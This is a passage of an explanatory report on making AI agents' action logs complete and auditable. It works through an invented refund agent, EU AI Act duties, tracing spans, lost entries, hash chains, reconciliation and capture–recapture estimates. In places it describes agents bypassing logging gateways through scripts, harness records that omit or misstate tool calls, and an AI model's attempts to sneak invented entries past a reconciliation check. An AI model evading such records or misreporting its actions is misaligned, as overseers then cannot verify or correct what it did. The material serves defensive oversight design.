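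Even a complete list of tool calls and approvals may not show whether human oversight worked. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation and weak oversight, which ordinary system logs don't capture. The shop's reviewer might approve 240 euros after reading the file or click "approve" without opening it, and the log entry would be the same. To tell the two apart, the shop would have to record what she opened on her screen and when, which would mean monitoring her work more closely.

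### Duties under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act partly addresses what a trace must contain. It requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify when a system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and support monitoring after it goes on sale and while it is in use.

The Act separates the provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. According to *Agentic process evidence*, Article 19(1) requires the provider to keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose. The minimum is six months, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26(6), in the text adopted in 2024, sets the same minimum for logs under the deployer's control. A shop that buys its agent from a software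 company and stores the logs itself would have this second duty. Article 21(2) also requires a provider to give a competent authority access to the logs on a reasoned request, according to *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026).

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable in July 2026. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I.

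The refund agent is probably not a high-risk system, because Annex III does not list refunds for household goods. It covers uses such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). That could change if the shop also let the agent assess customers' creditworthiness for paying in instalments.

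For most high-risk systems, the Act does not list the fields a log must contain. Article 12(3) does so only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* notes that the Act's documentation and record-keeping provisions never mention agents. They use the word "traceability" once and don't define it.

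A company could therefore meet the logging duty and still be unable to answer an auditor. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a bare log may satisfy part of Article 12 but fail as evidence for Article 14, which requires that people can effectively oversee the system. This is one legal analysis, and the provisions do not yet apply. The bare list in the refund example still illustrates the concern, because it records all seven events automatically but nobody could use it to show that the reviewer had any control over the payment.

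### Standards, guidance and the missing threshold

Technical standards may fill in the detail. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on logging for AI systems. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, it covers common capabilities, requirements and an information model for recording events, for use alongside a risk management system. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June 2026 that the standard was still at the final-draft stage. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gives 14 June 2027 as the publication date of the European version.

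The European standards bodies are also drafting a logging standard, prEN 18229-1, in CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The public could comment on the draft until 20 August 2026. A company designing a log now can use the drafts as a guide, but the details will probably change.

International guidance on agents from 2026 goes further than the Act and treats auditability as a separate principle. Under this guidance, authorized people should be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, during a run and afterwards. The developer should log inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs and outcomes, as well as the agent's reasoning, including the plans it rejected. The deployer should adapt the logging to its own use, protect the log from tampering and monitor it for signs of problems. The guidance is not binding, and it recommends logging more than the policy-relevant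 actions that Nian and colleagues want recorded.

None of this amounts to a completeness score. Article 12 contains no percentage, the retention duties specify only a number of months, and the published scope of ISO/IEC 24970 doesn't mention a threshold. Nian and colleagues define a run as auditable if all six metrics in the table, and the protection of the record against changes, reach levels that the company has set. But they don't say how high those levels should be, and they say the right values probably depend on the risks, the rules and the law in each case. A vendor that advertises a trace as "legally complete" because it covers 95% of actions has chosen that threshold itself.

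The shop can set separate targets for different actions. If its agent makes 8,000 payments a month, 99% coverage still leaves 80 payments with no entry. That is hard to defend when the payment service has its own list to compare against, so the target for payments should be 100%. The shop could accept less for order lookups, which change nothing in a customer's account. It also matters which entries are missing. Losing the entries for 80 random payments in a brief outage is less worrying than losing them for 80 payments that all followed a blocked request.

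### Retention and privacy

A fuller trace contains more personal data. The refund agent's log could hold names, addresses, photographs of people's kitchens and complaints that mention an illness. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to limit personal data to what they need for a stated purpose and to keep it no longer than necessary. The GDPR applies to the shop's log whether or not the agent counts as high-risk under the AI Act.

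The shop can set a different retention period for each field. It needs the forecast and the outcome until it has computed the month's calibration figures. It needs the payment details for as long as a customer can contest the refund or accounting rules require them. It may need the photograph only until the 30-day check is over. Fidelity falls as the shop deletes fields on schedule, so each fidelity figure should be reported with its measurement date. Planned deletions should not count as logging failures.

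Nian and colleagues treat privacy as a constraint on how companies collect and store evidence. They suggest selective recording, redaction, hashed summaries and access controls, but acknowledge that they haven't shown which of these preserve enough detail for an audit.

Selective recording is the simplest option. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes a tiered log for research agents, with identifiers and hashes for most items and fuller evidence for selected claims. The shop could likewise keep full details of payments and approvals and only brief entries for routine lookups. It would have to choose the tiers in advance, because it couldn't expand a brief entry later if nobody had kept the underlying data.

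Redaction removes or masks sensitive parts of an entry. If the shop blanks out a field without explanation, an auditor can't tell a deliberate removal from a logging fault. The entry should therefore state what the shop removed, when and under which rule. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for recording agent runs, attaches such a statement to each run's record.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a piece of data. The shop could delete the text of an email after 90 days but keep its hash. If the customer later produced a copy, the shop could hash it and compare the two hashes. Hashing hides short or predictable values poorly. There are only 100,000 possible amounts from 0.01 to 1,000 euros, so anyone with the log could hash them all and find the one that matches. Mixing a secret key into the calculation prevents this, as long as the key stays secret. Some rules also can't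 be checked from hashes alone. For example, a hash doesn't show whether a payment was above 200 euros, so the amount has to stay readable.

By limiting access, the shop can keep a detailed record without showing it to everyone. Shi and DiFranzo point out that different people need different views of the same action. A developer needs errors and system states, while an auditor needs permissions, policy versions and decisions. A customer may need only the action that affected her, the authority the company claims for it, the organization responsible and a way to have it corrected. If all the views share one action identifier, the customer can refer to the same payment that the auditor sees. The shop should also log who opens the full record, because people may be tempted to misuse it.

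Reviewers have an interest in privacy too. If the shop removed their names, it would recreate the gap in the detailed log, and auditors would again be unable to decide the two rules about approvers. The shop could instead store a staff number and let only one or two people look up the name. Those people could then check that reviewer 17 had completed her training and had not approved a refund on her own order. Before adopting any such privacy measure, the shop can apply it to a copy of last month's log and count how many of the six rules an authorized auditor can still decide.

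## Capturing actions and protecting the record

Once the shop knows which actions and fields it needs, it has to decide where in the system to record them. It also has to keep entries from getting lost before they reach storage and make sure any later changes to them can be detected.

### Where to record an action

When the refund agent pays back 240 euros for the faulty coffee machine, the model generates a payment request, the harness picks it up, a gateway may check it, the operating system sends it over the network, and the payment service carries it out. Each of these components is a possible capture point, a place where software can record the action.

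| Capture point | What the record contains | What it can lack | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account | What the model reports doing, and its stated reasons | Anything the model omits or gets wrong | A few extra words |
| Framework instrumentation | Model calls, tool calls, retries and blocked requests | Tools that nobody instrumented, and what happened after a request left | Upkeep as the framework changes |
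| Gateway | Calls that pass through it, with their arguments and the decision to allow or block them | Planning, local tools and calls by another route | A short delay per call, and one more server that can fail |
| Operating system | Programs started, files opened and network connections made | The purpose of an action, and usually the content of encrypted messages | Large volumes of data that are hard to interpret |
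| Receiving service's log | What the service carried out | Blocked requests, reasons and often the run identifier | Access to another organization's records |

The agent's own account is useful as a record of its stated reasons, but the shop still has to check whether the agent took the actions it describes, as with the flight-booking agent.

Framework instrumentation is code inside the harness that writes an entry whenever the harness calls the model or a tool. It can record which model reply led to which request, including requests that never left the harness, such as the blocked attempt to pay 260 euros. According to OpenTelemetry (2026), an open-source project that develops common formats for recording what software does, a developer has to find suitable places in the framework to attach the recording code, match the framework's operations to standard names, test the result, and maintain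 it as the framework changes. Many companies skip this work. AWS's *Observability and monitoring for agentic systems* lists monitoring servers but not agents' tool calls as a common problem.

A gateway is a server that stands between the agent and its tools or models and forwards each request. One gateway can cover several agents built on different frameworks. Wang (2026) points out in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that a gateway's record is not a complete trace, because planning, local tools and calls that bypass the gateway need separate instrumentation. TrueFoundry, which published the article on its website, sells a gateway and so had no commercial reason to exaggerate this limit. The shop can close one gap by storing the payment service's password only in the gateway. A payment request by any other route then fails, whether it comes from a careless developer, an agent looking for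 a workaround or someone trying to avoid the log.

Recording by the operating system also covers programs whose developers never added recording code. In October 2026, OpenTelemetry released version 1.0.0 of software that records running Linux applications this way, without changes to their source code. The entries are harder to use in an audit because a refund, for example, might appear only as an encrypted connection to the payment company at 15:43, with no amount or run identifier. If the agent uses a tool that runs on another company's computers, the shop's operating system doesn't record what the tool did there.

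The payment service's log is the best evidence that money moved, since a separate company writes it when making the payment. But the log doesn't include the 260-euro request, which the shop's software blocked, or the reviewer's approval. If several of the shop's programs share one account, the log may not show which of them made the payment.

The shop therefore needs at least the harness's record and the payment service's log. The gateway's record would help less if it were kept in the same trace store as the harness's, because a single outage could then remove both.

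### What a gateway costs

Nian and colleagues report the delay added by Aegis, software that checks each tool request before it runs. Aegis extracts the text from the request, scans it for signs of risk and applies the company's rules. It then allows the request, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, these checks added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, with a 95th percentile of 14.7 milliseconds and a 99th of 23.1. A model call typically takes between one and 30 seconds, so checking the four tool calls in the kettle run would add only about 33 milliseconds to a wait of several seconds or more.

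False alarms may be a bigger problem for the shop than the delay. Aegis wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%. At four tool calls per run, the refund agent makes 40,000 calls a month, and the same rate would stop about 480 of them by mistake. If they all went to the reviewer, they would take up almost half of her 1,000 cases. Six false alarms are too few for a precise estimate, so the true number could be from about 180 to 1,000 a month.

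Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they tested their own tool, so an independent test would be more convincing. The timing test used consecutive calls, and the delay could be longer when hundreds of requests arrive at once. Aegis recorded the tool, arguments, output, time and decision for each call, but only part of the chain of people and agents behind it.

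### A run as linked spans

Tracing software usually stores a run as a set of spans. A span is a timed record of one operation, such as a model call or a tool call. Each span contains its own identifier and the identifier of its trace. Every span except the first also contains the identifier of its parent, the operation it is part of. An auditor can follow the parent identifiers to rebuild the run as a tree.

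OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* give standard names to the parts of such a tree, so that different companies' tools can read the same data. An `invoke_agent` span covers one use of an agent, `chat` covers a model call, and `execute_tool` covers a tool call. The kettle run might look like this, leaving out all but one of the model calls:

| Span | Parent | Operation | Start |
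|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | `invoke_agent` refund agent | 10:14:01 |
| 2 | 1 | `execute_tool` check identity | 10:14:03 |
| 3 | 1 | `execute_tool` look up order | 10:14:05 |
| 4 | 1 | `chat` (the model gives its forecast and decides to pay) | 10:14:06 |
| 5 | 1 | `execute_tool` pay refund | 10:14:08 |
| 6 | 5 | Transfer, as the payment service records it | 10:14:08 |
| 7 | 1 | `execute_tool` send email | 10:14:10 |

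Span 6 comes from another company's system. It can join the tree only if the shop sends its trace identifier and the identifier of span 5 with the payment request, and the payment service keeps them and shares its span. The same applies when one agent hands work to another. A post from CNCF, the foundation that hosts OpenTelemetry, describes a production system in which a sub-agent's work appears as a branch of the main agent's trace.

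A span that follows the conventions can still lack what an auditor needs. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* make a tool's arguments and result optional, with a warning that they may contain sensitive information. The fields listed for a tool call do not include who approved it, who made the request or which rule allowed it. For the 240-euro payment, the default fields would cover three of the eight that the shop requires: the identifiers, the time and the agent's version, which is on the parent span. If the shop also recorded arguments and results, it would have the same five fields as the debugging trace described earlier. It would have to define the other three itself.

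For production systems that handle sensitive or bulky text, the conventions recommend storing the text separately and putting a reference to it on the span. A company can then let developers read the spans without giving them access to customers' messages. However, the version published before mid-2026 still contained a note to define a common format for these references.

OpenTelemetry also gives the conventions the status "Development", so names and fields may change. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reported that the project moved them from its main collection to a separate repository in June 2026. The old page now contains only a short notice, OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, with a link to the new location. According to Wang, the new repository had no official release as of 21 August 2026.

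OpenTelemetry also advised makers of existing recording tools not to switch to the newer conventions by default. Two tools in the same company may therefore use different names for the same field, and a search for either name will find only some of the entries. The company should note which version of the conventions each tool uses and repeat its standard searches on known runs after every upgrade.

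### How entries get lost

Even a well-instrumented action can be missing from storage or arrive in a form that an auditor can't use.

| Cause | Visible symptom | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Whole runs are missing at a steady rate | Exempt payments and approvals |
| Full buffer | Entries from many runs are missing for the same period | Count dropped entries and keep a reserve on disk |
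| Crash before writing | A run has no closing entry, or its spans refer to a parent that is missing | Store an entry before each payment |
| Truncated content | Text breaks off, often at the same length | Record the original length and a hash |
| Broken link | One run appears as several short traces | Send the run identifier with every request |
| Uninstrumented shell | A long command has no entries beneath it | Record at the gateway or in the operating system |
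| Clock error | A result appears earlier than its request | Synchronize clocks and number the entries |

To save money, tracing software may deliberately store only a sample of the runs, often favoring those with errors. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 refund runs had a tool error, and the software kept all of these and 10% of the rest. It would store 1,450 runs, 34% of which had an error, although the true share is 5%. The shop could correct its monthly figures with the weights described earlier, but weighting can't recover the trace if a customer complains about one of the 8,550 missing runs. CNCF also recommends keeping simple counts, such as how often each tool succeeds or fails. If the software counts every call before sampling, the shop will still know how many calls there were.

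Trace data can also be lost because of how software sends it. CNCF advises collecting spans in memory and sending them in batches, so that a tool doesn't have to wait for each span to reach storage. If the trace store is unreachable, the agent keeps working, but the company may lose some trace data. That is sensible for debugging, but risky if the trace is the only evidence of a payment.

Suppose the shop's programs share a buffer that holds 2,000 spans, and together they produce 50 spans a second. If the trace store goes down, the buffer fills in 40 seconds, so a 30-second outage would lose no spans. In a ten-minute outage, the programs would produce 30,000 spans and lose 28,000 of them.

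A crash loses whatever is still in memory, often including the `invoke_agent` span at the top of the tree. Tracing software normally sends a span only when its operation ends, and the `invoke_agent` span ends last. If the harness crashed after the kettle payment, the spans for the identity check and the order lookup might already be in storage, but the payment span and the `invoke_agent` span might be lost.

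For payments, the shop can avoid this by storing a short entry before it sends the request and another when the reply arrives. If the harness crashes in between, the auditor finds a request without a result and knows which payment to check. But the agent has to wait for storage before it pays, and can't pay when storage is down. The shop might accept that for payments and approvals but let routine lookups use the buffer. This matches CNCF's advice to keep an append-only audit record separate from the traces that developers use.

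Truncation shortens individual fields. The conventions allow tools to shorten long messages, and trace stores often have their own size limits. In a long exchange with a customer, truncation may remove her last message, in which she withdrew the request. If many stored messages are exactly 4,000 characters long, the limit is probably 4,000. Storing the original length shows the auditor whether a message was shortened, and storing a hash of the original lets her verify a full copy found elsewhere.

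When the links between entries break, the entries remain in storage but are hard to use. If one agent calls another without passing on the trace identifier, the second agent starts a new trace, and AWS warns that the fragments can't be reassembled into the workflow. This is more likely between organizations, because the other company's software may discard an identifier it doesn't use. The shop can reduce the risk by also putting the run identifier in an ordinary field of the payment request, such as the merchant's reference, which the payment service is likely to keep for its own purposes.

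A shell is a program that lets an agent run almost any other program by typing a command. Suppose the agent writes a script that pays 40 refunds and starts it with one command. The harness records one tool call, with the script's name and the message "finished", while the payment service records 40 payments. This can happen without anyone hiding anything, since a script is often the sensible way to do repetitive work. Nian and colleagues suggest scanning the code before deployment for tools that lack structured logging. A scan can identify the shell as a gap, but it can't show which commands the agent will run.

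Clock errors can reverse the order of events. The shop received the kettle forecast at 10:14:07 and sent the payment request a second later. If the payment service's clock is three seconds slow, its log shows the transfer at 10:14:05, and the agent appears to have made its forecast after the payment. The parent identifiers help establish the order, because the transfer belongs to span 5 and can't have begun before it. The shop can also number the entries in each run as it creates them. These numbers show the order on one machine without relying on its clock, and a jump from 4 to 6 shows that entry 5 is missing.

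When no entries arrive, the agent may have done nothing or the recording may have stopped. OpenTelemetry points out that the dashboard looks the same in both cases. The recording software can send a short signal every minute, even when it has no actions to report, so that staff notice when the recording fails.

The CNCF and AWS guidance and the OpenTelemetry conventions cited here contain no measured loss rates. Another company's rate would be of limited use anyway, because losses depend on local settings, traffic and outages. In the buffer example, the loss is zero in a 30-second outage and 93% in a ten-minute one. The shop can measure its own pipeline by sending numbered test calls through a copy of the system, under heavy load and with the trace store switched off, and counting how many never arrive.

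### Four levels of protection

An entry that reaches storage can still change. A developer might edit it by mistake, or a manager might want a payment without approval to look smaller. AWS warns that logs in editable storage have less value as evidence. Nian and colleagues define four levels of protection:

| Level | Protection |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, so someone can change an entry without detection |
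| 1 | Append-only storage, which accepts new entries but doesn't allow anyone to delete or reorder old ones |
| 2 | A hash chain, in which changing one entry invalidates the links after it |
| 3 | Digital signatures, which outsiders can check without relying on the original system |

Nian and colleagues surveyed mostly research systems and audit frameworks, and found only two approaches with any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection. Aegis reaches level 3.

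If the shop's administrator can switch off append-only protection, delete an entry and switch the protection back on, an outside auditor has to trust the administrator. Some storage services let the shop lock entries until a fixed date, so that even its administrators can't delete them sooner. Mistakes can't be removed before then either, so the shop has to remove sensitive details before it writes an entry.

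### A chain of three entries

In a hash chain, the software computes each entry's hash, or fingerprint, from both the entry and the previous fingerprint:

h_i = H(h_{i−1}, entry_i),

where H is the hash function, and h_i is the fingerprint of entry i.

Real hash functions are too long to work through by hand, so this example uses a toy one. It multiplies the previous fingerprint by 31, adds 17 times the amount paid, and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from 0.

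| Entry | Payment | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 euros | 31 × 0 + 17 × 64 = 1,088 | 088 |
| 2 | 240 euros | 31 × 88 + 17 × 240 = 6,808 | 808 |
| 3 | 35 euros | 31 × 808 + 17 × 35 = 25,643 | 643 |

Suppose someone changes the second payment to 190 euros, so that it no longer seems to need approval. An auditor who repeats the calculation gets 31 × 88 + 17 × 190 = 5,958, whose last three digits, 958, don't match the stored 808. To hide the change, the person would have to replace 808 with 958 and recompute the third fingerprint, which becomes 293. The altered chain is then consistent, and the auditor can detect the change only if she knows from another source that the chain used to end in 643.

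The toy function would be useless in practice because it gives payments of 1,240 euros and 240 euros the same fingerprint. Aegis uses SHA-256, which produces 256-bit fingerprints, and nobody is known to have found two inputs that share one.

Digital signatures make the chain harder to recompute. The recording software signs each entry and its fingerprint with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Someone who can edit the log but lacks the secret key can't produce valid signatures for 958 and 293. Someone who has the secret key can re-sign the whole chain, so the shop should keep the key where neither the agent nor the log's administrators can use it. A valid signature shows that the key holder's software signed the entry, but the entry may have been false from the start.

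The chain also has to remain checkable after planned deletions. If a fingerprint covers the full text of an email, nobody can check that link once the shop deletes the text. The shop should compute the chain from a hash of the email instead.

### Missing entries in a valid chain

Now suppose someone deletes only the third entry. The remaining fingerprints, 088 and 808, and their signatures are still correct, so the log looks exactly as it did before the third payment. A crash that destroys the most recent entries has the same effect, so the auditor can't tell whether someone deleted the entry, a crash destroyed it, or no third payment took place.

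She can detect the cut if the shop has sent a checkpoint, such as "3 entries, last fingerprint 643", to someone outside, a practice called anchoring. A log with only two entries does not match this checkpoint, and neither does the recomputed chain that ends in 293. The outsider could be the auditor, a timestamping service or another company, and the checkpoint contains no customer data.

| What happened | Chain alone | Chain with signatures | Chain with outside checkpoint |
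|---|---|---|---|
| Someone changed 240 to 190 | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Someone changed 240 to 190 and recomputed the chain | Not detected | Detected, if the key is safe | Detected |
| Someone deleted entry 3 | Not detected | Not detected | Detected |
| The software never recorded a payment | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected |

The scale that Nian and colleagues propose has no separate level for anchoring, so a log can reach level 3 and still lose its latest entries without anyone noticing. An auditor should ask whether the shop signs its entries and how often it sends checkpoints.

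A checkpoint protects only the entries that existed when the shop sent it. If the refund agent produces five entries per run, the log grows by 50,000 entries a month, or about 70 an hour. Someone could typically remove at most the last 70 or so entries without detection if checkpoints are hourly, or nearly 1,700 if they are daily. The outsider also has to expect the checkpoints on a schedule, because otherwise the shop could stop sending them unnoticed.

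Finally, suppose a script started from the shell pays a customer 500 euros between the second and third payments, without the recording software capturing it. The log still contains payments of 64, 240 and 35 euros, and its last fingerprint is still 643. Every signature is valid and the chain matches the checkpoint, but comparing the log with the payment service's list for that day reveals the omission, because the list contains four payments.

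## Estimating how much is missing

To compute the action coverage rate, the shop needs to know how many policy-relevant actions took place, and it can't get that number from the trace. A month's trace with 7,760 genuine payments has 100% coverage if the agent made 7,760 payments and 97% if it made 8,000.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proves that reading the trace more carefully cannot solve this problem. Suppose an agent's log for a month contains only payments that followed the rules. In one possible history, the log is complete. In another, the agent also made a payment that broke the rules and was never logged. If no outside record differs between the two histories, any method of checking must give the same verdict on both, and a verdict of "compliant" would be wrong in the second. The methods below for estimating the number of actions are ordered roughly from strongest to weakest.

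### Reconciliation with an independent ledger

Reconciliation means matching the trace, entry by entry, against a record of the same actions that somebody else kept. Financial auditors do this in both directions. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, the auditing standard ISA 315 separates completeness (every event is in the record) from occurrence (every event in the record happened). Auditors test completeness by checking that each item in an outside source appears in the company's books, and occurrence by checking the reverse.

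For the invented refund agent, the payment service's list for the month gives these results:

| Direction | Items | Matched | Unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the payment service's list to the trace | 8,000 payments | 7,760 | 240 |
| From the trace to the payment service's list | 7,790 entries | 7,760 | 30 |

Coverage is 7,760/8,000, or 97%. The other 30 entries are a separate fault and don't affect coverage. The harness may have logged declined payments as successful or written some entries twice, or somebody may have invented entries. If the shop compared only the totals, 7,790 and 8,000, it would report 97.4% coverage and miss the 30 false entries.

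This calculation has no sampling error because it uses every payment. If the matching took manual work, the shop could check a random sample of 400 payments instead. If 388 of them had a trace entry, the estimate would again be 97%, with a 95% interval from about 95% to 98%. The sample has to come from the payment service's list, because a sample from the trace could never include a payment missing from it.

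The result is only as reliable as the ledger, which may itself be incomplete. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the service receiving a request issue a signed receipt for it. It points out that a log operator could return only ten of twenty existing receipts, and those ten would still pass every cryptographic check. It suggests downloading the whole log instead of asking for selected entries, or keeping receipts in several independent logs. For payments, the shop has a simpler test. If the 8,000 refunds total 576,000 euros, the same amount should have left its bank account.

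The ledger may also include actions by somebody else. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* gives a constructed example in which a mail gateway shows four external emails from an agent's account, but the agent's signed log has three. The log may have lost an entry, the agent may have sent the fourth email by another route, or a person may have used the account. If staff at the shop made 40 of the 240 unmatched refunds by hand, the agent made 7,960 payments and its coverage was 97.5%. Giving the agent its own account with the payment service would distinguish its payments from those made by staff.

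Finally, the ledger has to be independent of the software under test. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a system that issues a receipt for every tool call and compares the receipts with what the agent reports. It can find calls that the agent invented or omitted. But the agent's own runtime issues the receipts, so a payment that bypassed the runtime would have no receipt.

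### Measured losses in coding agents

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tried two-way reconciliation on coding agents. Software outside the harness kept a ledger of every message between the harness and the model, every program the agent started and every file it changed. They checked for messages in the ledger that were missing from the harness's own record and, separately, for material in the record that was missing from the ledger.

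For the main test, the researchers fixed their matching rules before running the agents. They then made one careful change to a copy of each of 66 records. The checks found 29 of the 30 omissions, 16 of the 17 rewritten items and all 19 invented ones. The check for invented material raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records. Readers who saw only the record were much less reliable. On an earlier set of 115 altered records, the most discriminating AI reader noticed 49% of the changes, and panels of three people noticed 37%.

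The ledger also revealed losses that nobody had introduced deliberately. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call per reply. When the model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. Across 28 runs, the saved records lacked 37 of the model's 412 tool calls (9.0%), and 19 runs were missing at least one call.

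Nearly all of the missing calls had never run. Of the 37, the harness had rejected 21 because they came in groups and 14 because they contained an argument it doesn't accept. The other two are unexplained. Excluding the rejected calls, 2 of 377 were missing, or about 0.5%. An auditor may still need records of the rejected calls, just as she needs the refund agent's blocked request for 260 euros to see that the agent tried again.

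The rate also varied between harnesses. The same check found no omissions in the 56 records from the test's two other harnesses. Across all the experiments, Dai and colleagues judged 33 of 365 unaltered records misleading, nearly all from SWE-agent.

These runs lasted at most seven minutes each and took place in a sandbox. No comparable figure seems to exist for an agent in production, so the shop can't compare its 97% with a published norm.

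### Matching errors

Some calls appear lost only because the matching rule can't match them. In another experiment, Dai and colleagues reconciled 2,082 of 2,144 model calls, or 97%. The other 62 had too little text to match: 50 were empty "submit" calls that ended a run, and 12 were commands shorter than the rule's 20-character minimum. Counting these 62 as lost would have meant reporting a 3% loss without evidence for it.

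Legitimate differences between two records can also look like faults. With only the exceptions the researchers had named in advance, the check for invented material flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. Most of these ended with a tool output that the harness never sent back to the model, so the ledger of messages could not contain it. After the researchers added more exceptions, the number fell to one. But exceptions written after seeing the results can hide real faults, so the later test with fixed rules is better evidence.

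The shop should match payments by transaction number. Matching by amount and time would fail if the two systems' clocks disagreed or if the payment service listed a refund from 31 March under April. It might also wrongly match one trace entry to two payments if two customers each received 64 euros in the same minute and the trace contained only one of the payments.

Each ledger item should therefore confirm only one entry. Dai and colleagues asked an AI model with access to their rules to get invented material past the check. All 35 attempts that reused a genuine sentence from the record succeeded, because one ledger item could confirm both the original and the copy. The researchers then changed one line to enforce the one-entry limit, and all 50 attempts in the next round failed.

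Tool calls can also be miscounted. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026), a study of recorded coding sessions, counted each call once because resuming a conversation copies its earlier calls into the new transcript. *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026) warns that a training-software metric with a name ending in "tool_calls" actually measures time in seconds. That study also had to move its own counter, which would otherwise have mixed the agent's calls with those of the program that scored the agent.

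### Sequence numbers and markers

When there is no outside ledger, the shop can look for gaps in the entry numbers described earlier and for missing markers at the start or end of a run. If the highest stored entry numbers from each of the month's runs add up to 49,900 but only 49,400 entries are stored, at least 500 numbered entries, or about 1%, are missing.

The true loss may be larger. If a crash loses the last two entries of a run, they leave no gap in the numbering. An end marker helps, especially if it records how many entries the run should have. If 60 of the 10,000 runs have a start marker but no end marker, the shop knows which runs to investigate, though not how many entries they lost. Numbering the runs as well would reveal missing runs.

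An action that the harness never tried to record, such as a payment made by a script, gets no number and so leaves no gap in the numbering. That could explain why 3% of the shop's payments are missing from the trace but only 1% of its numbered entries are.

The usual order of work can also suggest that something is missing. *Abducing Compliance of Incomplete Event Logs* (2016) gives an example in which every run of a process has to start with a certain event, but one trace starts with a later one. If the people involved followed the process, the first event must be missing from the log.

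Assuming that the agent followed the rules is a serious problem in an audit. If a refund trace has no identity check before the payment, an auditor who makes this assumption will conclude that the log is missing an entry and may overlook a violation.

The method also misses optional actions. *DFAH-Bench* (2026) removed tool calls from the records of 48 runs by a financial agent. A check for compulsory tools flagged 24 of the incomplete records but missed the other 24, in which the deleted calls were optional. Comparing the records with a second set, made as each tool finished, flagged all 48 and raised no false alarms. But the same process produced both sets, so the comparison would have missed any call absent from both.

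### Seeded test actions

The test calls mentioned earlier went through a copy of the system. The shop can also send a known number of invented requests through the live system, direct the refunds to its own test account, and count how many appear in the trace. For example, it might seed 300 refunds and find all 300.

This doesn't show that the loss rate is zero. If the rate were r, the chance of losing none of 300 independent actions would be

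(1 − r)³⁰⁰.

If the loss rate r is 1%, the chance of losing none of the 300 seeded payments is about 5%, so the 95% upper bound on the loss rate is about 1%. When no entries are lost, this bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of seeded actions. The shop makes 8,000 payments a month, so the result is compatible with almost 80 lost entries a month. The shop would need about 3,000 seeded payments with no losses to lower the bound to 0.1%. If it lost three of the 300, the estimated loss rate would be 1% and the upper bound about 2.6%.

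The calculation assumes that seeded actions are as likely to be missing from the trace as real ones, so their timing matters. If the shop sent all 300 on a quiet Tuesday morning, they would miss an outage on Friday. If it spread them at random over the month, there would be about a 95% chance that at least one fell within a seven-hour outage, which is roughly 1% of the month.

The kind of action seeded matters too. If all the seeded refunds are for 20 euros, they never go to the reviewer, so they don't test whether the trace still records a refund after a long wait for approval. Seeded requests that pass through the harness don't test scripts that bypass it. In the invented month, all 300 seeded refunds could reach the trace even though 240 real payments did not, if the missing payments were all large or made by scripts. The bound of 1% applies only to actions like those the shop seeded,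 so the report should describe the seeded actions.

Developers should not be able to recognize the test requests, because they might give those requests special treatment. The shop also has to mark the tests where the agent cannot see, so that it can remove them from its accounts and calibration figures.

A related test checks whether the reconciliation works. The shop copies a complete month of records, deletes entries at random, and counts how many deletions its matching program finds. A program that finds only half of them would make the trace look more complete than it is. Dai and colleagues used this approach when they deliberately altered records.

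### Capture–recapture

Sometimes the shop has two records of the same actions but knows that both are incomplete. Suppose its mail company provides no list of sent emails. The gateway logged 9,000 emails, the framework logged 8,500, and 8,100 appear in both. Capture–recapture uses this overlap to estimate the total number sent. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. They mark one catch, release it, and count the marked fish in the next.

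The framework recorded 8,100 of the gateway's 9,000 emails, or 90%. If it also recorded 90% of the emails that the gateway missed, its 8,500 emails are 90% of the total, so the total is

9,000 × 8,500 / 8,100 = 9,444.

| | In the framework's record | Not in the framework's record |
|---|---|---|
| In the gateway's record | 8,100 | 900 |
| Not in the gateway's record | 400 | About 44 (estimated) |

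The two records together contain 9,400 different emails, so about 44 are in neither. A standard formula for the sampling error gives a 95% interval of about 30 to 59. The interval is narrow because the overlap is large, but it is valid only if an email missing from one record is no more likely to be missing from the other.

Shared blind spots violate this assumption. Suppose a script sent another 500 emails by a route that neither the gateway nor the framework records. The counts of 9,000, 8,500 and 8,100 would stay the same, and so would the estimate and its interval. But the true total would be 9,944, with 544 emails missing from both records.

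Partial dependence has a milder effect. Let θ be the odds that the framework recorded an email that the gateway also recorded, divided by the odds for an email that the gateway missed. The number in neither record is then

θ × 900 × 400 / 8,100.

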